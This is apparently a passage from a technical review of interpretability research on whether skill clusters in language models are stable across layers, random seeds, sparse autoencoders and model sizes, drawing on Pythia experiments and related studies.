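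The results also depend on how the scores are combined. They are usually averaged, which lets a few large scores dominate or opposing scores cancel. When Vitel and Chhabra replaced averaging with a vote by every layer and validation example on which training examples to remove, TracIn on the last layer of Mistral 7B rose from rank 12 among the configurations to rank 1. Averaging may therefore explain part of the last layer's poor reputation. QDG's cosine has the same weakness because it sums over the blocks, weighting them in proportion to their gradient lengths. One alternative would be to find a sample's nearest neighbors in each block separately and count each block's list as votes.

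Neither side's results show which layer gives the best skill clusters. A layer can be good at exposing mislabeled examples, whose errors are unusual, without separating one skill from another. The average cosines don't show which layer is best either, because the same average can come from clear clusters or from none. The news data have four categories, so if these are equally common, about a quarter of all pairs share one. An average of 0.23 could mean that all pairs are slightly similar, which would be of little use for clustering, or that pairs from the same category have a cosine of 0.92 and all others 0, which would give four very clear clusters.

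One of Vitel and Chhabra's findings partly applies to skill clusters. Influence scores from different layers fell into early, middle and late groups, with similar scores within each group and only weak correlations between groups. These scores use the same kind of gradient comparison as QDG's table. If early and late layers rank examples differently, clusters based on their gradients will probably differ too, although an influence score averages over many comparisons and clustering uses each one separately.

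### Skills spread over several layers

If a skill uses several layers, each layer contains only part of the mechanism. One way to reassemble the parts starts from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits each weight matrix into simple *subcomponents* and estimates how important each one is for a given input. In toy models whose computations span two or three layers, the subcomponents closely matched the computations for individual input features. But each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so the method doesn't identify which ones work together.

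*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* correlates the importance scores of every pair of subcomponents across many inputs, links the subcomponents according to these correlations, and applies spectral clustering. The clusters therefore contain pieces of the model instead of samples. The method recovered the known circuits in synthetic models. In small language models, it found clusters that span several layers and seem to have consistent functions, such as tracking the main entities in a text or handling verb tense. The paper treats these as hypotheses to test causally.

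*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) groups subcomponents by another criterion, minimum description length. The aim is to find the grouping that gives the shortest description of which parts matter for each sample. If two subcomponents matter for the same 1,000 samples, listing them as a pair takes 1,000 entries instead of 2,000. If they rarely matter together, pairing them makes the description longer, because both would be listed even for samples where only one matters.

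The recovered circuits show that an algorithm can reconnect a skill's parts across layers. They are weaker evidence that clustering samples by a single layer would miss the skill. If two subcomponents in different layers have highly correlated importance scores, they matter for nearly the same samples, so either layer alone would pick out those samples. The skill cluster could still be right, even though a single layer would give an incomplete picture of the mechanism.

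Clustering by a single layer can't distinguish two skills that use the same subcomponents in that layer. Suppose one skill uses subcomponents A and X, and another uses A and Y, with A in an early layer and X and Y in a later one. Clustering by the early layer merges the two skills, while clustering by the later layer separates them. Skills can also differ in earlier layers and overlap in a later one. In the circuits that Marks and colleagues traced, the two mechanisms for predicting "to" stay largely separate until the last layer, so clustering by the last layer alone could merge them.

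Correlating subcomponents doesn't fully solve this problem. If the two skills are equally common, rare, and never needed for the same sample, A has a correlation of about 0.7 with both X and Y, while X and Y are almost uncorrelated. Standard spectral clustering gives each subcomponent one label, so it must either assign A to only one skill or group all three together. Synthetic models with shared subcomponents like A would be a harder test, especially if researchers also clustered the samples using each layer separately and compared the results with the known skills.

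## How much depends on random seeds

Two runs with identical settings can produce different clusters because several steps of the procedure use random numbers. A *seed* is the number that starts a random number generator, and runs with the same seed make the same random choices. Researchers who call a result stable across seeds may be referring to any of four sources of randomness, and instability means something different for each.

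| Source of chance | What the researcher repeats | What disagreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the clustering algorithm | Only the clustering step | The algorithm got stuck in a poor solution, or several solutions are about equally good |
| Samples drawn | The analysis, with other text and the same model | There are too few samples to pin down the groups |
| Estimation of the signal | The measurement, with the same samples and model | The measurements are too noisy to compare samples closely |
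| Training seed of the language model | The model's training and everything after it | The models learned different skills, or implement the same skills differently |

Only the training seed is relevant to whether different models acquire the same skills, but the other sources of chance also make the clusterings of two separately trained models differ, unless the researcher controls for them. For example, two models' clusterings might agree with an ARI of 0.55. If restarts of the algorithm on one model agree with an ARI of 0.6, that score is little evidence that the models differ. If restarts agree with an ARI of 0.95, differences between restarts don't explain the lower score between models.

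### Restarting the clustering algorithm

The last step of QDG, k-means, starts from random centers. Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, tested how much the starting centers matter, though for clusters of reasoning problems rather than skills. They describe each problem that a language model failed to solve by three numbers calculated from the model's failed attempts, and use k-means to divide the problems into four clusters, normally starting from centers chosen in advance. For the test, they ran k-means 50 times from random centers on 1,625 problems that Qwen3 models had failed, and matched each new set of clusters to the original four. They then took 251 problems that another model, R1-Distill, had failed and assigned them to the clusters from each run. The original clustering had put 83 percent of these problems in one cluster, and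 that cluster was again the largest for R1-Distill in 42 of the 50 runs.

R1-Distill's problems mostly stayed together in every restart, with between 71 and 82 percent of them in a single cluster. In the other eight restarts, that cluster matched a different one of the four original clusters, so the boundaries among the Qwen3 problems must have shifted.

This is an easy test because there are only four clusters. Random matching would find the right cluster a quarter of the time, compared with once in 400 for a clustering as fine as QDG's. A cluster with about four fifths of the problems is also likely to reappear, and the test doesn't count problems that switch between the other clusters. Restarts often agree well when there are so few clusters. *A Two-Channel F-Transform Representation for Early Trajectory Characterization in Iterated Correlation Dynamics* (2026), which clusters numerical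 data unrelated to language, reports an average ARI between restarts of 0.988 for two clusters and 0.970 for three, and lower values for more clusters.

Clustering runs with different seeds can agree moderately even when the data has no real clusters. *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) ran k-means from different starting points on random data with no groups, and the average ARI between runs was 0.33. That is well above chance because each run divides the same cloud of points into compact regions, so close neighbors usually end up in the same cluster.

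Low agreement doesn't prove there are no groups either, since k-means can get stuck in a poor solution. According to *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), k-means converges reliably when clusters overlap heavily, but even many restarts may not be enough when they are well separated. The paper cites benchmarks by Fränti and Sieranoja in which repeating k-means 100 times reduced the share of erroneous clusters from about 15 to 6 percent. With a better rule for choosing the starting centers, the share fell to 1 percent.

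Researchers can often tell these cases apart by comparing how well the runs fit the data. K-means is designed to minimize the total squared distance between the samples and their centers. If one run has a clearly lower total, the others got stuck at worse solutions and can be discarded. If two runs have almost the same total but different clusters, the data give no reason to prefer either, and further restarts won't help to choose between them. For QDG, this check would need only the stored table of similarities, but Michaud and colleagues give no score for agreement between restarts.

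The conductance algorithm of Gordon and colleagues does not use cluster centers, but it takes its starting samples in a random order, which could also change the clusters where several groups lie close together.

### New samples and noisy measurements

Drawing new samples affects rare skills most. If a skill applies to one sample in 1,000, a set of 10,000 contains ten such samples on average, but about one set in 15 contains five or fewer. The skill's cluster may then disappear from a second run even though the model hasn't changed. A larger set of samples would bring it back.

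To calculate an ARI, the researcher needs overlapping draws. For example, two random selections of 80 percent of the samples share about 64 percent of the full set. Alternatively, the researcher can assign a fixed set of held-out samples to the nearest clusters from each run, much as Islah and colleagues did with R1-Distill's problems.

*Structural Inference* (2025), an earlier study of susceptibilities, repeats its principal component analysis on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset. It compares summaries rather than memberships, reporting the mean and standard deviation of how strongly each type of text and each attention head contributes to the leading components. The paper calls this kind of stability a prerequisite for assigning meaning to the components, and the same standard seems reasonable for clusters.

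QDG's signal has almost no estimation noise. QDG calculates gradients exactly, apart from rounding, so repeating the calculation for the same sample and model gives the same result. Michaud and colleagues mention noise in the gradients, but they presumably mean differences between samples that use the same skill, which repeating the calculation wouldn't reduce.

Estimates of susceptibilities depend on randomly drawn settings of the model's parameters. Researchers approximate averages over such settings with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient descent so that it samples settings near those of the trained model (Wang and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning*). If the 400 settings that Gordon and colleagues drew were independent, an estimated correlation near zero would have a standard error of about 0.05. Successive draws resemble one another, so the true error is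 probably larger.

This error may disturb the clusters less than its size suggests. If all samples share the same draws, two samples whose losses respond identically at every setting get identical susceptibilities, whatever the draws are. The error mainly affects distances between samples that respond differently. Repeating the draws with a new seed and reclustering the same samples would show how much the error affects the clusters.

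### Training the model again

Until recently, researchers had few sets of language models that differed only in their seed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides one, with ten training runs for each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Nine of the ten runs are new, and the other is the original Pythia run. The seed changes both the initial parameters and how documents are packed into training sequences, so either could cause a difference between two runs.

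Runs of the same size generally reach similar accuracy on standard tests, except for two runs of the largest model, which had sudden spikes in training loss. Runs with similar accuracy can still give different answers. The researchers measured agreement on individual multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which, like the ARI, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. If four answers are equally popular, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models pick the same answer on five questions out of eight. Some of the disagreement may come from questions on which models this small can only guess, so it doesn't prove that the models have different skills.

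Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full predictions instead of their answers. They used five runs per size and 4,662 tokens from the Pile. For each token, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two runs' probabilities $p$ and $q$,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

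which is zero if the two runs make the same prediction and grows as they differ. For example, if there were only two possible tokens and one run gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gave 0.5 to each, the divergence would be 0.37 nats. Averaged over tokens and pairs of runs, it goes through four phases.

| Training steps | Agreement between runs | What the models predict |
|---|---|---|
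| 0 to 16 | Barely changes | Nearly the same probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Mostly how common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to use the context, each run in its own way |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly, faster in larger models | Use longer contexts increasingly well |

Runs of the smallest models with different seeds never reconverge. Their predictions are about as far apart at the end of training as at the beginning, when they agreed only because none of the models had learned anything. The average loss falls throughout training, so the runs can all get better at predicting text while becoming less alike.

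The runs also end up agreeing more on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they agree even less after training than they did before it. We would expect this pattern if every run learned the common skills but each learned different rare ones. Michaud and colleagues, whose results on a parity problem varied irregularly with network size, similarly suggest that a network's initial parameters may influence which quanta it learns. But Fehlauer and colleagues compare predictions rather than clusters, and two models with the same skills could still disagree on rare words because each has seen too few examples to estimate their probabilities well.

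Runs with different seeds agree strongly on tokens that the finished models predict with near certainty. QDG's loss filter keeps only such tokens, so the runs should mostly agree on the output for its samples, though they may arrive at it differently. Wang and Murfet give an example from a small synthetic task in which a model has to recognize correctly balanced brackets. A model can check that every bracket closes in the right order, or it can merely count whether there are as many opening as closing brackets. Both methods classify all the training examples correctly, and trained models differ in which one they use. The methods give different answers only on strings such as "())(", which has as many opening as closing brackets but in the wrong order. Two models that use different methods could have quite different gradients on examples where their answers agree.

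The closest thing to a comparison of skill clusters across training seeds uses susceptibilities. *Structural Inference* repeats its analysis on three more models with the same architecture and training data but different seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the susceptibilities in several such runs using UMAP, which places similar samples close together in a low-dimensional picture. According to the paper, the maps show an "astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure. For example, particular types of token gather at the same end of each map, and spacing tokens form a fin sticking out from the rest. The average susceptibilities for each type of token also develop similarly in each run. They differ most between runs after the types begin to separate.

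This suggests that coarse groups reappear after retraining, but it is only weak evidence that individual clusters do. The paper compares the maps by eye, and two maps can have the same overall shape even if many samples have changed neighbors.

### What repeated runs could show about quanta

With only one training run per model size, Michaud and colleagues couldn't tell whether a sudden drop in the loss on a token was real or noise. They suggest testing whether the average loss across several seeds falls smoothly. PolyPythias now provides runs with several seeds for five model sizes.

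The average could be misleading, though. Suppose that at one size, five of ten runs have learned a quantum and have a loss of 0.1 nats on a token, while the other five have a loss of 3.1. The average is 1.6, which looks like partial progress, but no run has a loss near 1.6. If the hypothesis is right, the losses on a monogenic token at such a size should form two separate groups, whereas if learning is gradual, they should spread around the average.

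Nobody appears to have published a repetition of QDG across models trained with different seeds. It would be feasible, because the model in the original study has about 70 million parameters, counting its embedding and unembedding matrices, and PolyPythias has ten runs of that size. Computing nine more similarity tables, at a few hours each, would take perhaps a day or two on the same kind of processor.

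Restricting the comparison to samples that all ten models predict well would make the models appear to agree more, because any skill that only some of them have learned is excluded before clustering. A researcher could count how many samples each model would have kept on its own to see how much the restriction leaves out. Running k-means repeatedly on each model would show whether the clusters differ more between models than between repeated runs on the same model.

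### Sparse autoencoder features as a comparison

The best measurements of seed dependence come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rather than skill clusters. An SAE's encoder determines how active each feature is, and its decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers can train several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting values. This is closest to restarting a clustering algorithm, because the language model stays the same, so it doesn't test whether two language models learn the same features.

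For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) first trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on a middle layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

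By this rule, 42 percent of the features were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, the share was 30 percent. Among nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, so the rule doesn't require features to be nearly identical. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so accidental matches are very unlikely.

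A feature without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity with it of about 0.1 and responded to something else. In an automatic test of how well a description predicts where a feature is active, the court feature's description scored 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Likewise, being able to name a cluster doesn't show that it is stable, because it could still be missing from the next run.

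Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability separately for each feature. They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting values. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. If $X_i$ is the count for feature $i$, its estimated chance of reappearing is

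$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

They called a feature stable if this was at least 95 percent and unstable if it was at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of the features were stable and 10 percent unstable.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's. In GPT-2, a feature had on average about a 75 percent chance of reappearing, which corresponds to two SAEs sharing about 75 percent of their features, far more than Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent. The studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues' matching rule is more lenient because it ignores the encoder. Their rule also doesn't require one-to-one matches, but adding that requirement barely changed which features matched.

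Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In the next table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the SAE reproduces. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the most active features for each token. In the other two types, that number can vary.

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
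| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The most stable SAE type here reproduces the activations least well, so choosing a method for its stability alone would be a mistake. The same holds for clustering, where putting all samples in one cluster is perfectly stable but uninformative. But the JumpReLU SAE has far fewer unstable features than a TopK SAE with the same explained variance, so an SAE can be more stable without being less accurate. In the main TopK setting, the share of unstable features levels off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens, so more training doesn't eliminate them.

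Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features and found that losing stable ones did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions, although they removed four unstable features for every stable one. That ratio more than offsets the difference in frequency, since stable features are active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent. Unstable features mostly respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments, while more of the stable ones respond to phrases and grammatical roles.

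### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

An unstable feature's direction may have no counterpart in another SAE even though both SAEs represent the same region of the activation space. Similarly, two different pairs of axes, such as north and east or northeast and southeast, can describe every point on the same flat map.

Gerasimov and colleagues created this situation in an artificial dataset with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features independent directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while the 20 in the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing. The SAEs recovered the plane more reliably than the individual directions in it.

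In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupy a smaller part of the space than the stable ones. Their effective rank is roughly 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features account well for another SAE's unstable features. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions would capture about 60 percent of the variance of features spread evenly in all directions.

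In a second, more convincing test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize unstable features from their decoder directions in one SAE, and it worked about equally well on another SAE. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was around 0.7. If a tenth of the features are unstable, labeling every feature unstable would score only 0.18. Unstable features therefore seem to lie in a recognizable region that recurs across seeds, though the researchers don't claim this explains every unstable feature.

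### From features to clusters

In clustering, too, individual boundaries may be arbitrary even when coarser groups are reproducible. Suppose 500 samples form ten uniform groups of 50 and the researcher asks for 20 clusters. If each run splits every group in half at random, the ARI between two runs is about 0.46, even though neither run mixes samples from different groups. The researcher could recover the ten groups by merging clusters that exchange members between runs. A low ARI between two fine clusterings therefore doesn't rule out a stable coarser one.

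The parallel with subspaces is even closer inside spectral clustering. When several eigenvalues are almost equal, as in the earlier example with 400 equal groups, tiny changes in the similarities can rotate the corresponding eigenvectors. This rotation alone doesn't affect k-means, which uses only the distances between samples, and rotation preserves those. But if there is no gap after the 400th eigenvalue, a tiny change can also replace some of the directions that the 400 coordinates span, which changes the distances.

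Researchers could also record how often each pair of samples falls into the same cluster across many runs on the same samples. Pairs from a stable skill would be together in nearly every run. A polygenic sample such as D in the three-parameter network might join A in half of the runs and C in the other half. The record would then show both connections, while a single run would show only one.

The percentages of features that SAEs share across seeds, such as the 30 percent found on Llama 3 8B, don't predict how much skill clusters will agree, which could be much more or much less. Training an SAE is a long process that can settle on many different dictionaries, and repeating it takes a lot of compute. QDG computes its clusters from a fixed table, so a researcher can repeat the random step hundreds of times and keep the best result.

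The evidence that stable features matter more doesn't apply to skill clusters either. Gerasimov and colleagues could remove a feature from the reconstruction and see how the model's predictions changed, but deleting a skill cluster from the list changes nothing in the model. To run a similar test, researchers would have to identify the parts of the model used to predict the cluster's samples, then check whether disabling them harms predictions on those samples more than on others.

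## Whether small and large models give the same clusters

Two models of the same size should learn roughly the same quanta, apart from chance differences. If the quantization hypothesis is right, a larger model has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus more from further down the same list. The small model's skill clusters should then reappear in the larger model, along with new ones.

### What should persist

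The hypothesis also gives a rough estimate of how many samples should be affected. Suppose every sample needs one quantum and the frequencies follow the power law implied by the Pythia models' scaling exponent of 0.083. The 1,000 most common quanta would then cover about 46 percent of samples, and the 100,000 most common about 63 percent. If a small model had the first 1,000 and a large model had all 100,000, nearly three quarters of the samples the large model could handle would rely on quanta that both models have.

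A test has to allow for skills that only the larger model has learned. If a researcher requests 400 clusters from both models, the new skills take up some of the larger model's 400, and old clusters may merge even though no skill has disappeared. Using only samples that both models predict well avoids most of this problem but, as in comparisons between training seeds, leaves out new skills.

The larger Pythia models may also have learned hardly any more quanta than the smaller ones if data was the main limit, since all of them were trained on the same text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from the same ordered list of quanta and assumes that both model size and the amount of unique data limit how many quanta a model learns.

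A more basic objection, which Michaud and colleagues raise against their own prediction, is that scaling might totally change what networks learn. For example, a small network might memorize common sums one by one, while a larger network learns to add. Clustering by gradients might then give each sum its own cluster in the small network but group all the sums together in the larger one. The larger network would lack the memorized sums, so the small network's quanta would no longer be a subset of the larger network's. Michaud and colleagues also concede that larger networks learn more efficiently in practice, whereas in their theory extra parameters only add capacity.

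### Loss on single tokens across sizes

Michaud and colleagues plotted the Pythia models' loss on individual tokens. Some tokens improve at one model size, but most improve at several. We can't tell from these curves whether small and large models give the same clusters, because the curves show how well each model predicts a token, not how it makes the prediction.

The Pythia models' losses also don't fall into two separate groups, unlike those on the parity problem, where a network has either solved a subtask or not. Even the sudden drops in loss are hard to interpret. Each of the seven models is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before, so a gradual improvement between two neighboring sizes looks like a sudden drop.

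A sample that improves at several model sizes can change clusters when a larger model gains a second quantum for it without losing the first. A small model might predict "35" in the earlier sentence about a woman's age only by counting up, so the sample would join the number sequences. If a larger model also tracks how age changes with the year, the sample might join other statements about age. The larger model would still have the small model's skill, but a method that gives each sample one label would show only that the sample had moved. A low ARI between the clusters from two model sizes therefore wouldn't refute the prediction.

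QDG's samples should be less prone to this than most, because the loss filter ensures that new quanta can lower their loss by at most another 0.1 nats. If the clusters changed a lot even on these samples, that would suggest the larger model had replaced the small model's mechanisms instead of adding to them.

More recent measurements give a simpler picture of how models learn individual tokens. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, used more than 110 training runs with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token $i$:

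$$\ell_i(a) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + \Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(a-\tau_i))\big].$$

Here $a$ is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the model size, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls by $\Delta_i$ to a final level of $\ell_i^{\text{post}}$. The drop is centered at $\tau_i$, and $\lambda_i$ sets its steepness. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on a token typically stays level, falls over a limited stretch and levels off again. They could closely reconstruct how fast the average loss falls with training steps, data and model size by giving every token a drop of the same shape and varying only its position.

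The formula allows only one drop in loss per token. If the loss on a token fell from 4 nats to 2 and later from 2 to 0, the fit would return one broad drop centered between the two. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to extract the dominant drop from noisy data and don't claim that it has exactly this shape. Their result is therefore compatible with smaller improvements at other sizes, so it doesn't establish that most tokens have a single drop, which would make giving each sample one label easier to defend. It also doesn't show that tokens with drops at the same point depend on the same skill.

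### The cost of running QDG on larger models

Comparing QDG clusters across model sizes would be more direct, but Michaud and colleagues ran the method on only two language models, the smallest Pythia model and TinyStories-33M. These were trained on very different text, so it would be hard to tell whether size caused any difference between their clusters.

The main obstacle to testing larger models was computation. Even for the small Pythia model, the gradients of 10,000 samples contain 190 billion numbers, which take up about 760 gigabytes at four bytes each, while the processor had 80 gigabytes of memory. The time to compare all pairs of samples is proportional to the number of parameters and to the square of the number of samples. Comparing the same samples with the 6.4-billion-parameter model would take about 340 times as long, or six weeks if the small model took three hours.

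A random projection like the one Marks and co-workers used would avoid most of this extra computation. It shortens every gradient to the same length, so comparing gradients takes equally long for every model. The added time for a larger model comes mainly from computing the gradients. Still, nobody appears to have published QDG clusters for two model sizes from the same family.

### Six Pythia models

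The most direct test so far uses susceptibilities instead of gradients. Gordon and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the same 780,000 samples in six Pythia models and ran the same clustering algorithm on each model's results. They drew 400 sets of parameter values for each model, but some of the other settings differed between models.

| Model | Components | Weight of the loss, $n\beta$ | Steps between draws | Clusters |
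|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 32 | 3 | 55 | 510 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | 3 | 120 | 358 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | 3 | 200 | 254 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | 3 | 140 | 311 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | 10 | 160 | 241 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | 10 | 160 | 249 |

The number of clusters falls by half between 14 million and 70 million parameters and then changes little, although the largest model is 20 times the size of Pythia-70M. If every new quantum added a cluster, the number should rise with model size.

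Gordon and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Sampling nearby parameter settings is harder when there are more parameters, distances are noisier when there are more components, and larger models may respond to more patterns in each sample.

The largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest but used the same number of draws, 400, so its susceptibilities could well be less accurate. Measurement quality can have a large effect on the number of clusters. Switching to Gaussian noise in Pythia-14M lowered the count to 288, nearly as large a drop as going from the smallest model to the largest.

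Additional components can hide a cluster by adding noise to the distances between samples. Suppose every component adds independent noise with a variance of 1. With 32 components, the squared distance between two samples from the same group averages 64, with a standard deviation of 16. With 410 components, it averages 820, with a standard deviation of 57. If being in different groups adds 48 to the squared distance, the increase is three standard deviations with 32 components but less than one with 410. Adaptive link weights don't fully solve this problem, because the algorithm first chooses each sample's neighbors by the unadjusted distances.

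Real susceptibilities are strongly correlated between components, and additional components may add useful information as well as noise. The number of components also can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-31M and Pythia-70M both have 56 components, yet the number of clusters in the table falls from 358 to 254. Researchers could test how much the components matter by reducing every model's susceptibilities to 32 numbers per sample and clustering again, without repeating the compute-heavy sampling.

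The third possible cause makes the counts almost useless as a test of the hypothesis, because the count could fall when a model has learned more. A larger model may have more skills and use several of them for each sample, so fewer samples would have one dominant pattern and fewer tight clusters would form. Gordon and colleagues suggest using dictionary learning, which describes each sample as a mixture, to recover more structure from larger models.

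The two largest models are the best matched, with the same number of components and the same sampling settings. They have 241 and 249 clusters, but those clusters may not contain the same samples.

### Whether the small model's clusters survive

Gordon and colleagues also tested whether the clusters persist without relying on those found in the larger models. They kept the 510 clusters from Pythia-14M, linked the samples using each larger model's susceptibilities, and recalculated each cluster's conductance, the share of its link strength that leads out of it. The clusters had conductance significantly below 1 in every larger model, whereas random sets of samples had conductance of about 1. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the clusters are genuine patterns that the larger models also respond to.

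The result shows that the small model's clusters aren't random with respect to the larger models, but random sets are a weak baseline. An average cluster has 976 of the 780,000 samples, so a random set of that size keeps only about 0.125 percent of its link strength inside. A cluster that kept 10 percent inside would do 80 times better, even though 90 percent of its link strength would still go to samples outside it.

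Clusters from the small model can also have low conductance in a larger model even if the boundaries between them have disappeared. Suppose the larger model completely mixes two equally large clusters, and the combined group has no links to other samples. Half of each cluster's links then lead to the other cluster, so each has a conductance of 0.5, well below 1. The combined group has a conductance of 0, so the algorithm would select it over either half. The larger model would have one cluster where the small model had two, yet both old clusters would pass the test. If all 510 clusters merged in pairs like this, 255 would remain, close to the number found in Pythia-1.4B. Such merging would produce the same two main findings, though the paper doesn't show that it happened.

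Some clusters would probably hold together in any language model because their samples are very similar. One consists of the token "will" in various contexts. Another contains variable names at the start of equations such as "Let p(b) = -b - 14", from a collection of computer-generated math problems with highly repetitive wording. To show that more than the wording holds a cluster together, one would have to find that its conductance is lower than that of random sets with the same correct tokens.

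Pythia-14M groups samples by more than their correct token. It separates asterisks used for multiplication from those used for formatting, and the "00" in a time of day from the "00" in a hexadecimal number. It also groups several different variable names that follow a multiplication sign. These clusters would make a better test than the "will" cluster. Researchers could measure how strongly the two kinds of asterisk are linked in each larger model, which would show directly whether the distinction persists.

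Even if small and large models give the same clusters, they may not share a mechanism. Susceptibilities depend partly on patterns in the text, which are the same for every model, so two models that respond to the same patterns can produce similar clusters even if they compute their predictions differently. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the same structure in the data. This doesn't require a shared mechanism, but a list of quanta that stays the same across model sizes does.

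Gordon and colleagues also compared their clusters from Pythia-14M with sparse autoencoder features from the larger Pythia-70M, and found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. A feature matched if it was unusually active on the correct token in at least 80 percent of the cluster's samples that they checked. They measured the activity after the model had read that token, so a feature that only detects the word "will" could match the "will" cluster. The matches are therefore better evidence that the two models detect the same patterns in text than that they predict text in the same way.

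The clusters that larger models produce on their own are harder to reconcile with the idea that every cluster persists. If each cluster in Pythia-1.4B corresponds to at most one in Pythia-14M, at least 261 of Pythia-14M's 510 clusters have no counterpart in the larger model. Gordon and colleagues report that nearly all clusters in the larger models have a recognizable pattern, and that most of these patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. This fits the prediction that old skills survive, but it gives little evidence of the new clusters that should appear alongside them. However, the problems that reduce the cluster count could also hide new clusters.

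Because all six models processed the same samples, Gordon and colleagues could calculate the ARI and the containment score for any two of them from existing data. They could also measure the conductance of the largest model's clusters in the smallest model, which would help identify new clusters. Either comparison would need a baseline from models of the same size trained with different seeds, since these would also disagree to some extent.

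### The order in which models learn skills

The prediction that small models' skills persist assumes that models of all sizes learn skills in the same order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this assumption with 91 tasks they designed, such as copying text, forming plurals and naming capital cities. They followed ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training and recorded when each model first exceeded 80 percent accuracy on each task.

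They compared the resulting orders with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across all 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying generally came early, and translation came after simple changes to words.

Model size seems to affect the clusters about as much as training data does. Within the OLMo-2 family, the correlation was 0.93 between the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but only 0.72 between those with 1 and 13 billion. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model correlated more strongly with Crystal (0.92), a model of the same size trained on a different, code-heavy mixture, than with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model (0.80).

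The agreement also depends on what counts as learning a task. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and the lowest was below 0.1. They argue that a fixed accuracy threshold is more meaningful, because a weak model can reach most of its best score without being able to do the task. That is reasonable, but the fixed threshold may inflate the agreement. Tasks that a model never learns tie for last, so two models can agree partly because they both fail the same difficult tasks.

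The hypothesis says that the order in which models learn quanta depends on how often each quantum is needed to predict text. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes competing explanations, in which learning one skill triggers the next, or broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. Whether clusters persist across model sizes depends less on the reason for the order than on whether models of different sizes share it.

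Liu and colleagues' results are decent evidence that small and large models largely learn skills in the same order, at least for the skills people thought to test. But learning tasks in the same order doesn't imply having the same clusters. Two models can learn to form plurals at the same point in the sequence but use different mechanisms, and their gradients could then group the samples differently.

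### Models with billions of parameters

Few researchers have looked for skills without predefined labels in models much larger than these. Susceptibilities take a lot of computation to estimate. Gordon and colleagues needed 40 Nvidia H200 processors for up to five days for each of their two largest models, and they say nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a frontier model. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested their split loss curves on models with at most about 40 million parameters.

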